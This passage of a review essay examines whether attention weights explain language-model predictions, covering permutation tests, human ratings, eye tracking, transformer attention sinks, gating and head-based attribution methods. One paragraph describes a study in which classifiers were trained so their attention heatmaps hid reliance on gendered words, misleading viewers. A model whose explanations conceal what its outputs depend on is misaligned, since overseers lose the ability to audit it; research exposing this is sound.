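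The tasks differ most sharply in the models' accuracy. Permuting the weights lowered the IMDB model's accuracy from 91 to 84 per cent and the bAbI model's from 98 to 24 per cent. These figures do not depend on the annotators. They repeat the earlier permutation experiment on a smaller sample and have the same weakness, because permuting the weights in the bAbI model also disrupts the only path from the question to the answer.

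Vashishth and colleagues still regard this study as support for their claim. The ratings alone do not support a division between the two kinds of task. The 14.5-point gap between the datasets may also reflect how easy the examples are to judge. The answer to a bAbI question is usually a word in a short passage, while many words in a film review bear on its sentiment.

Combining the ratings with the accuracy figures gives a fairer test, which the researchers did not report. When the permuted weights happened to fall on relevant words, the bAbI model was right 43 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent otherwise. For IMDB, the figures were 79 and 85 per cent. This pattern is expected if the claim is true, but the bAbI model was still wrong more than half the time when the weights fell on relevant words, and they did so in only about 22 bAbI examples and 12 IMDB examples.

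The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 on IMDB and 0.82 on bAbI. Bibal and colleagues take this to suggest that the words with the highest weights can form a plausible explanation. But kappa measures only agreement, and it would be just as high if the annotators had agreed that most of the words were irrelevant. Half of the examples had permuted weights, and many of those examples were probably easy to reject, which would have raised the agreement.

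### Two film reviews

Vashishth and colleagues accept that the IMDB weights generally made sense to the annotators, but argue that the weights still behave like a gate. They cite the earlier example of a review that calls a film "great" but says it is "too bad" that it is unavailable on home video. The highest weights in that review fell on both positive and negative words.

This example does not distinguish a gate from attention. Attention weights are never negative, so any attention layer that selects the relevant words will highlight evidence for and against a label in the same way. An NLI model could also do this if one part of the premise supports the hypothesis and another contradicts it. A person deciding whether the review is positive would also need to notice "bad" before dismissing it as a comment about home video. The researchers do not say how often the weights fell on both kinds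 of words, so it is unclear whether the example is typical.

They use a second review as evidence that the weights do not matter. The review calls the film "terrible", the acting "lame" and the writing "so bad", and the prediction stays the same when they move the weights to other words. By Sun and Lu's analysis, we should expect this result when nearly every word with a clear sentiment is negative, as in this review. The model may still have relied on the words it originally weighted most.

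### Choosing between two heatmaps

The human evaluation in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* compared an ordinary LSTM with the Diversity LSTM, whose training discourages similar hidden vectors, on the same examples. Fifteen computer science graduates took part, and three of them judged each example. They saw the text, both models' predictions and both attention heatmaps, and chose the heatmap that better explained the prediction. They could skip an example if they had no clear preference.

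The annotators also judged which heatmap was more complete (highlighted all the necessary words) and which was more correct (highlighted only important words). For each dataset, the table shows the percentage of 200 examples on which most annotators preferred the Diversity LSTM.

| Dataset | Kind of task | Better overall | More complete | More correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | single | 72.3 | 64.9 | 89.5 |
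| SNLI | pair | 62.2 | 67.7 | 61.1 |
| Quora | pair | 88.4 | 88.2 | 92.1 |
| bAbI, one supporting statement | pair | 99.0 | 95.8 | 99.0 |

Punctuation probably explains part of this preference, since most readers would find a heatmap that highlights full stops a poor explanation. The ordinary LSTM gave punctuation about twice as much attention as uniform weights would have on Quora, and even more on Yelp, while the Diversity LSTM largely ignored it.

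In both models, the weights for text pairs depend on the second text, which is Vashishth and colleagues' condition for interpretable attention. Yet the annotators almost never preferred the ordinary LSTM's heatmaps on bAbI. This is consistent with the high ratings that Vashishth and colleagues obtained on bAbI, because people can find a heatmap acceptable and still prefer another. But it means that a model can meet the condition and still produce heatmaps that could be much more convincing.

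On SNLI, annotators preferred the Diversity LSTM's attention heatmaps to the ordinary model's, even though its attention weights correlated less well with gradients. If gradients are a reasonable guide to what the model used, this result shows that people can find a heatmap more plausible even when it is no more faithful to the model.

### Words that people mark or look at

People can mark the important words in a text before seeing a heatmap, instead of rating one. According to Bibal and colleagues, Sen and others collected such annotations for text classification in 2020. The annotators agreed on about 70 per cent of their choices. The attention weights of bidirectional recurrent models matched these choices fairly well, and most closely for words that the annotators agreed on.

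The encoder made a difference here too. Zhao, Zhang and Zhang (2022) report in *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* that Sen's group found attention much less similar to human choices when the recurrent encoder read the text in only one direction. The task was the same, so it cannot explain the difference.

Zhao and colleagues used two existing sets of eye-tracking recordings, which show how often and how long a reader looks at each word. Eye tracking gives every word a score, whereas highlighting usually only separates important words from the rest. In one set, 12 people read 400 sentences from SST. In the other, seven people read 392 sentences from Amazon film reviews and Twitter and labelled each sentence's sentiment. For the SST sentence "The film often achieves a mesmerizing poetry", 32 per cent of the fixations were on "mesmerizing" and 3 per cent were on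 "a".

Their sentiment classifier had no encoder and scored each word embedding with a fixed query, so the gate argument applies fully to it. Even so, in the SST sentences, about half of the four highest-weighted words were also among the four that readers looked at most. In the other set, the overlap was about 40 per cent. Both overlaps were higher than with random weights.

The model also tended to give adjectives high weights. In the Amazon and Twitter sentences, adjectives were 2.9 times as common among the three words with the highest weights as in the sentences overall, and 1.8 times as common among the three words with the most fixations. In the SST sentences, the ratio was higher for the readers' fixations (2.0) than for the model's weights (1.7).

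The rank correlations in this study are harder to interpret because Zhao and colleagues took the absolute value of each sentence's correlation before averaging. A sentence in which the model and the readers ranked the words in opposite orders therefore counts as agreement. As a result, even random weights had an average correlation of about 0.2 with the model's weights.

### Eye tracking in question answering

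Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, applied eye tracking to a pair-sequence task. Twenty-three native English speakers read 32 film plots of 200 to 250 words. In the part of the study used for comparison with models, readers could see the plot while they chose one of five answers to a question about it. Their accuracy was between 93 and 100 per cent.

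The researchers trained LSTM, convolutional and XLNet models on the same task. XLNet is a transformer that its developers had already trained on large amounts of text. To compare a model's attention *M* with the readers' gaze *H*, they turned the gaze on each word *x* into a share of the total and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(H \parallel M) = \sum_x H(x)\log\frac{H(x)}{M(x)}$$

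The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical. For each plot, the researchers then counted how many of the nine best models of each type answered correctly, and checked whether this number was related to the divergence.

| Models | Accuracy on the validation set | Correlation between correct answers and divergence |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84.4 | −0.73 |
| Convolutional | 82.6 | −0.72 |
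| XLNet | 91.0 | −0.16 |

A negative correlation means that more models answered correctly when their attention was closer to the readers' gaze. The correlation was strong for the LSTM and convolutional models but not statistically significant for XLNet. XLNet was the most accurate model, but its attention was slightly less similar to human gaze than the LSTM's. Sood and colleagues conclude that researchers should not force every type of model to imitate human attention.

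The choice of plots weakens these correlations. Half were plots on which most of the LSTM and convolutional models had failed, and half were plots on which most had succeeded. Different people read the two halves, so some of the difference in divergence could come from the readers. XLNet answered nearly all the questions correctly, so its accuracy varied little, which makes a correlation hard to detect. The researchers also had to reduce XLNet's attention to one number per word. They took the largest weight in each token's list from the last layer, and another method might have given a different result.

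Gaze is also an imperfect record of which words matter for an answer. Sood and colleagues cite earlier research in which people looked longer at rare words and at the ends of sentences, where they had to draw inferences. In the SST example, "mesmerizing" is both a sign of positive sentiment and a long, uncommon word, so the fixations alone cannot show why readers looked at it.

### Convincing heatmaps that hide the evidence

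Ratings, highlights and gaze are evidence of plausibility. They cannot show whether the model used the highlighted words, because the people involved know the text and perhaps the prediction, but not how the model reached that prediction.

Bibal and colleagues describe a study in which Pruthi and others trained text classifiers on gender-biased data, so that the predictions depended heavily on words such as pronouns. Pruthi's group penalized the models during training for putting attention on these words. The models continued to use the words, but the attention heatmaps no longer showed this, so people who saw them could wrongly conclude that the models were unbiased. If people had rated these heatmaps highly, their ratings would have made the problem worse.

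Bibal and colleagues recommend training attention to match human highlights or eye movements as a way to make explanations plausible. Several of the studies they review found that this training also improved accuracy. But once a model has been trained to match people, its agreement with them is no longer independent evidence of what its predictions depend on. Developers would still need to alter the weights or delete words to find that out.

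### Trust and reliance

People can also try to use explanations to predict when a model will be right. Unlike plausibility ratings, this measures whether an explanation is useful. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, asked whether attention helps people make these predictions in tasks where it correlates with importance measures. They decided, citing Jain and Wallace, that text did not meet this condition, so they used image classification instead, with a VGG-16 model that identified bird species in photographs.

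In one study, 180 people with no background in computer vision or language processing were randomly assigned to nine groups. Everyone first saw images with a model's predictions. Five groups also saw heatmaps from different methods, three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw no explanation. Participants then judged whether the model would classify various images correctly.

Suppose the model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly. If a participant expects it to succeed on 60 of those 80, the participant's "justified positive trust" is 75 per cent. If the participant expects it to fail on 5 of the other 20, their "justified negative trust" is 25 per cent. Reliance is proportional to the sum of the two, so a participant cannot score well just by trusting the model every time.

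Trust and reliance did not differ significantly between the heatmap groups and the group with no explanation. Two other methods did significantly better than the heatmaps. One described the concepts that mattered to the prediction, such as stripes, and the other showed how an image would have to change to get a different label. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1 for usefulness, and the other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4. Ratings of how confident or understandable the explanations seemed did not differ significantly.

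In another test, participants compared three networks of different quality on images that all three had classified correctly. The heatmaps did not help them recognise the more reliable network.

These results have little bearing on attention weights, despite the paper's title. VGG-16 is a convolutional network without the kind of attention layer used in language models, and Akula and Zhu use "attention" for any map of the important regions of an image. Their five heatmap methods include LIME and SmoothGrad, which smooths gradients much as Ding and colleagues did in translation. In the debate about language models, these methods are the alternatives to attention weights. If the findings carry over to text, they are evidence against heatmaps in general as a guide for non-experts, including those from the saliency methods that Bastings and Filippova prefer.

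## Tests in transformers and current language models

The recurrent models of 2019 applied attention once, after encoding the text. A transformer's encoder uses attention in every layer to combine information from different words. This affects what researchers can learn by altering the weights, and it makes single-sequence and pair-sequence tasks less distinct.

### Two texts in one sequence

Vashishth and colleagues classified pairs of texts with BERT by joining each pair into one sequence, with a separator token between the two texts. The classifier received the final vector of the classification token, as it did for single texts.

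Every token in the sequence has its own query *q*, key *k* and value *v*, which each attention head computes from the token's current vector. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j*, and the resulting output for token *i*, are:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^{\top} k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i^{\top} k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here *d* is the length of each query vector. The base version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each. For a text of 20 tokens, it computes 57,600 attention weights, whereas a recurrent classifier computes 20. A heatmap with one shade per word has to condense these weights into 20 numbers, and researchers have no standard way to do this.

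Transformers also have residual connections, which add a layer's output to each token's existing vector instead of replacing it. A token therefore keeps information about itself whatever its attention weights are, and any one layer's attention weights describe only part of what determines the token's vector.

The two texts share one encoder. Premise and hypothesis words can exchange information from the first layer onwards, and both texts would still reach the classifier if the attention weights were uniform, unlike in the NLI models of 2019.

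The terms "single" and "pair" are harder to apply to a language model that reads a prompt. If the prompt contains a film review followed by the question "Is this review positive or negative?", the task is sentiment classification, but the model has to relate the question to the review. If the question is instead "What did the reviewer think of the ending?", the task becomes question answering, though the input format stays the same.

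In most current language models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer, therefore has a query that can reflect both the review and the question. Prompts for sentiment classification and question answering both meet Vashishth and colleagues' condition that the query must depend on the input. But the evidence for sentiment is usually spread throughout a review, while the answer to a specific question may be in one sentence.

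### Permuting the weights of BERT

Vashishth and colleagues repeated their permutation test on transformers. They shuffled BERT's attention weights in more and more layers and measured the model's accuracy on one single-sequence and one pair-sequence dataset. For translation, they trained a transformer on English–German text and shuffled the attention weights in its encoder, in its decoder, or between the two.

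Performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task, including text classification. Vashishth and colleagues attribute this to self-attention, which they exempt from their gate argument. On this account, whether attention weights affect performance depends on where the query comes from rather than on the kind of task.

However, the result does not establish that BERT's weights explain its predictions. Shuffling the weights does more damage in a transformer because it disrupts the encoding of the text. In the phrase "not good", for example, the vector for "good" may no longer receive information from "not", and later layers then process vectors unlike any they received in training. Accuracy would therefore fall even if the weights did not explain the predictions.

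Some difference between single-sequence and pair-sequence tasks also remains in transformers. With uniform attention, Neely and colleagues' DistilBERT model lost far less accuracy on sentiment tasks than on tasks with pairs of texts.

### Replacing attention with constant weights

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, used a gentler alteration. For each head, they averaged the attention weights over many texts, so that the weight from the fifth position to the third, for instance, became the same for every input. If *A*ᵢ is the head's matrix of weights for text *i*, the constant matrix over a set of texts *D* is:

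$$C = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|} A_i$$

Information still passes between words under these constant weights, but the pattern no longer depends on what the words are. For pairs of texts, the researchers put the separator at a fixed position in the middle so that the averages would line up across inputs.

They tested BERT and two later models of the same type, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, each in two sizes. They froze the models and trained only a small classifier on the token vectors from all layers. Replacing every attention matrix lowered scores by 8 per cent on average across six tasks. Replacing half of the matrices made little difference in almost all cases.

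The table shows RoBERTa's results on the four classification tasks. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, and in MRPC, whether two sentences are paraphrases. The scores are accuracy for SST and MultiNLI, F1 for MRPC, and a correlation for CoLA, where guessing would score 0. For the "no attention" column, the researchers set all the attention weights to zero.

| Task | Input | Base: original | Base: constant | Base: no attention | Large: original | Large: constant |
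|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | one sentence | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| SST | one sentence | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| MRPC | two sentences | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| MultiNLI | two sentences | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

The losses do not divide neatly between single-text and pair tasks. The largest was on a single-sentence task, CoLA, where the score fell by about a third. Hassid and colleagues write that no loss exceeded 20 per cent, which is true of CoLA only if they mean 0.20 on the scale from 0 to 1. The base model's smallest loss was on MRPC, but this is misleading because some models with constant weights barely beat always choosing the most common label on that task.

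MultiNLI and SST make a better comparison. With constant weights, RoBERTa lost roughly a fifth to a quarter of its advantage over guessing on MultiNLI and a tenth to a fifth on SST. Comparing two sentences thus seems to need somewhat more input-dependent attention than judging sentiment, as the DistilBERT results suggested. Judging grammar needs it most. Deciding whether "The boys was late" is acceptable requires the model to relate "boys" to "was", even though there is only one sentence. The need for input-dependent attention may therefore depend on how much a task requires relating particular words, whether or not those words are in different texts.

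The averages also show why many heatmaps would be uninformative. In about 90 per cent of the constant matrices, tokens gave much of their weight to themselves or their neighbours. About 40 per cent of the heads put most of their weight on the classification token or the separators. A heatmap from such a head looks much the same for every text, so it cannot explain why one review was labelled positive and another negative.

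Hassid and colleagues suggest that explanations from attention matrices may not be crucial to the success of these models. Two of their results limit how far this applies to current language models. Better models lost more performance when their attention was made constant, and all the models trained to predict hidden words lost more on that task than on classification. They attribute the second result to specialisation in training, since a model with a different training objective lost less.

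### Many sets of weights with the same output

Even when a head responds to the text, other weights may produce the same output. Brunner and others raised this problem, known as identifiability, in 2020. Suppose a head attends to three tokens whose values are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. The weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do the weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. A heatmap of the first set would highlight the middle token, while a heatmap of the second would highlight the other two.

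Real value vectors have more than one entry, but the same thing happens when the text is long enough. If *V* is the matrix with one value vector per row, then adding a vector δ to the weights leaves the output unchanged whenever:

$$\delta^{\top} V = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_j \delta_j = 0$$

The first condition contains one equation for each entry of a value vector, and the second keeps the sum of the weights at 1. With *d* entries and more than *d* + 1 tokens, there are more unknowns than equations, so a nonzero δ always exists. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough change will not make any of them negative. Value vectors in BERT have 64 entries, so every text of more than 65 tokens has alternative weights for every head.

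These alternative weights preserve the output exactly, while those that Jain and Wallace found preserved it only approximately. The same objection applies, since the head's queries and keys might never produce them, and some may differ only slightly from the original weights. Whether alternatives exist depends on the length of the text and the size of the value vectors. The task affects this only through length, since prompts with a long context have many more tokens than a single sentence.

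### Attention sinks and gates

Many language models put a large share of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The usual explanation is that a head's softmax weights must sum to one, so the head puts most of its weight on the sink when no other token is relevant. BERT's separator tokens have a similar role.

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the first token received 46.7 per cent of all attention in their standard model, averaged over the layers, and 83 per cent in one layer. A heatmap of these averaged weights would make the first token look by far the most important in every text.

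Their remedy was a sigmoid gate on the output of each head. If *x*ᵢ is the current vector of token *i* and *W* contains learned parameters, the gated output is:

$$o_i' = o_i \odot \sigma(x_i W)$$

With the gate, the first token's average share of attention fell to 4.8 per cent, and in the layer where its share had been 83 per cent, it fell to 4 per cent. Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants, using models with 1.7 billion and 15 billion parameters trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens of text. Gating the heads' outputs also made the models more accurate, raising the larger model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8 to 60.8.

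A gated model selects information in two places. The attention weights determine which tokens a head draws on, and the gate determines how much of the result gets through. If a head gives "guitar" a weight of 0.9 but the gate is at 0.01, the word has almost no effect through that head, and a heatmap of the weights does not show this. Vashishth and colleagues had treated attention over a single text as equivalent to gating, whereas a gated model uses both attention and gates on every input.

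### Learning which heads to trust

Averaging over all heads gives the sinks and the position-based heads as much influence as the heads that respond to content. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learned how much to rely on each head. Their method, AT2, gives each part *i* of the input, which may be a token or a sentence, the following score:

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_i^{\ell h}$$

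The number *a* is the attention that head *h* in layer ℓ gives to this part of the input, averaged over the words of the response. Each head has its own coefficient θ, which is the same for all texts. Equal coefficients would give ordinary average attention.

To find the coefficients, the researchers repeatedly removed a random half of the input and recorded how the probability of the model's original response changed. They then adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted these changes as well as possible. With 2,000 examples and 32 removals for each, this took about as much computation as running the model 64,000 times. Scoring a new response then takes less than half as long as running the model once.

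They evaluated the scores on new texts by removing the five highest-scoring parts and measuring the drop in the response's probability. They also removed random sets of parts and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on summarising news articles and answering questions about one or more passages. A separate test used a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that writes out its reasoning before answering.

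AT2 consistently outperformed average attention and a gradient method. It was about as accurate as fitting a separate model to many removals for each response, which is far slower. Average attention did poorly for Phi-3.5-mini, and earlier work had also found it accurate for some models and very inaccurate for others. Because the tasks were the same across models, the kind of task alone cannot explain why average attention is unreliable.

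In one example, a passage described an American football game, and the question was how long Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was. Phi-3.5-mini correctly answered 21 yards. One head in layer 19 put high weights on "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of his three field goals, while heads in layers 6 and 25 highlighted seemingly unrelated words. The token with the highest average score over all heads seemed arbitrary.

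The results are strong evidence that attention weights in language models contain faithful information about which parts of the input matter. They are weaker evidence for reading the weights directly, because the coefficients come from deletion experiments. The test also favors attention, because the researchers removed parts of the input by preventing every head from attending to them. A token that no head attends to therefore has no effect by definition.

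Cohen-Wang and colleagues name two further limits. A sum of separate scores cannot represent interactions, such as two sentences that matter only together. The weights are also the same whichever word the model chooses, as Ding and colleagues had pointed out for translation.

The same approach works with images. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses the attention of individual heads to predict how blocking a region of an image would change the text a model generates about the image.

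### Heads that find the relevant passage

Another line of research looks for attention heads with a particular function. In the "needle in a haystack" test, researchers insert a sentence that answers a question into a long, irrelevant text. Earlier work identified "retrieval heads", which put their highest weight on each word of the hidden answer as the model copies that word.

Copying is only one way to use a text, so Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, looked for heads that connect a question to the passages relevant to it. For a question *q* and a passage *p*, the score of head *h* is the total weight from the question's tokens to the passage's tokens, divided by the number of question tokens:

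$$\mathrm{score}_h(q, p) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i \in q}\sum_{j \in p} \alpha^{h}_{ij}$$

The question serves as the query and the weights fall on the passage, much as in the pair-sequence attention of 2019. The researchers used 70 questions about long chat histories to select the heads with the highest average scores on the passages that contained the evidence.

Disabling the top 32 of these heads in Llama-3.1-8B, about 3 per cent of the total, made the model fail almost completely at finding the hidden sentence. Disabling the 32 strongest copying heads did much less harm, although researchers had identified those heads with this same test. Only eight heads were in both groups. *MuDAF* (2025) reports a similar pattern for questions that require several passages. Disabling the 50 heads of Llama-3.1-8B that attended most to the right passages affected performance more than disabling random heads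 or copying heads did.

Zhang and colleagues also used the attention of selected heads to rank passages by relevance. The table shows how often, as a percentage, the relevant passages for new chat-history questions were among the highest-ranked. One method used every head, and the others used 16.

| Heads | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.8 | 57.2 |
| All | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| Copying heads | 81.5 | 70.7 |
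| Question-focused heads | 85.6 | 83.2 |

The researchers chose the heads because they attended to the right passages in the 70 examples, so their success on those examples is expected. Their success on new questions, and on a different task in which the model checked claims about books, is better evidence. Disabling the heads adds causal evidence that the model depends on them, but it removes everything the heads do, so it does not prove that each weight accurately measures a passage's importance.

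Before ranking the passages, the researchers ran the model again with "N/A" in place of the question and subtracted the attention each passage received in this run from its original score. Some of the attention to a passage is therefore unrelated to the question, even in heads that specialise in answering questions. This unrelated attention resembles attention with a fixed query, and an ordinary heatmap would include it.

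A model can also attend to the right passage and still use it badly. In the task with claims about books, attention ranked the relevant chapters among the top five 95 per cent of the time for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 98 per cent of the time for one with 70 billion. When the models then judged the claims from those five chapters, the smaller model's accuracy was 24 per cent and the larger model's was 74 per cent. Attention could not show why the smaller model so often drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. Ghaeini and colleagues had found the same gap in NLI.

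### Testing highlights against a known source

Most of these tests judge an explanation by how the model's output changes when parts of the input are removed. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) instead uses questions for which the source of the answer is known in advance. For example, one question asks where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. Without any context, a model answers "Newport". If it answers "Ankara" after being given a text that places the headquarters there, the answer must come from the text, and a good explanation should highlight that word.

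The study compared four methods on five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. Two methods used attention. The first took the weights of the last-layer head that contributed most to the answer. The second, MechLight, chose the head from any layer that most raised the score of the model's answer relative to the competing answer. The other two methods were deleting single words and Integrated Gradients.

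Each method was scored by the average reciprocal of the rank it gave the right word, so a word in first place counts as 1 and a word in tenth place as 0.1. With two conflicting texts, MechLight averaged 0.53, Integrated Gradients 0.44 and the last-layer head 0.16. With one text, MechLight did best, with a median of 0.35, and the last-layer head again did worst.

The best and worst methods in this comparison each use the attention weights of a single head, and they differ only in how the researchers chose that head. It is therefore hard to defend a general claim about whether attention explains a model's answers, even for one kind of task, without specifying which heads.

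Sun and colleagues also tested whether the highlights can be used to tell if an answer came from the text or from the model's memory. MechLight's results here are harder to trust, because its choice of head already depends on which answer the model gave. The last-layer head and Integrated Gradients were of little use, leaving about 91 per cent of the uncertainty about the answer's source.

All four methods became less accurate as the texts grew longer. When there were two long texts, the attention methods favoured the first and the other two methods favoured the second, regardless of which text the answer came from. In a sample of failures, the highlights often fell on punctuation, words next to the answer, or question words such as "who". Sun and colleagues caution that larger models and models trained to follow instructions may behave differently.

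### Classification and questions about a context

The most favourable results for attention come from prompts that require the model to find information in a context. Vashishth and colleagues expected such tasks to favour attention. Selected heads do perform well on them, but unselected weights often do not, even though their queries depend on the input. Cohen-Wang, Zhang, Sun and their colleagues did not run the same tests on sentiment or topic classification, so their results cannot show that attention explains answers about a context better than it explains labels.

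Answering yes-or-no questions is closer to classification. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tested ten language models on prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", with various verbs and false statements as X. For each prompt, the researchers measured the share of the last token's attention that went to the false statement, averaged over all heads and layers. In all ten models, this share was higher when the answer was wrong. The difference was statistically significant in nine models and remained so when the researchers accounted for the statement's length.

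Here even a plain average over all heads carried some information about the output. But this finding is a correlation across many questions, so it does not establish that attention to the false statement caused the errors, or that the weights would explain any single answer. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for language models, based on shifting attention from some tokens to others, verifying that it has moved, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

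A direct comparison would ask the same model two questions about the same reviews, one about the overall sentiment and one about a detail such as the ending. Researchers could learn AT2's coefficients for each question and compare how well the scores predict the effect of deleting sentences. They would also have to control for how widely the evidence is spread, for example by writing otherwise neutral reviews in which a single sentence reveals the sentiment, so that the evidence for each question is in one place. If attention then predicted the effects equally well for both questions, the spread of the evidence would account for the difference between the tasks.
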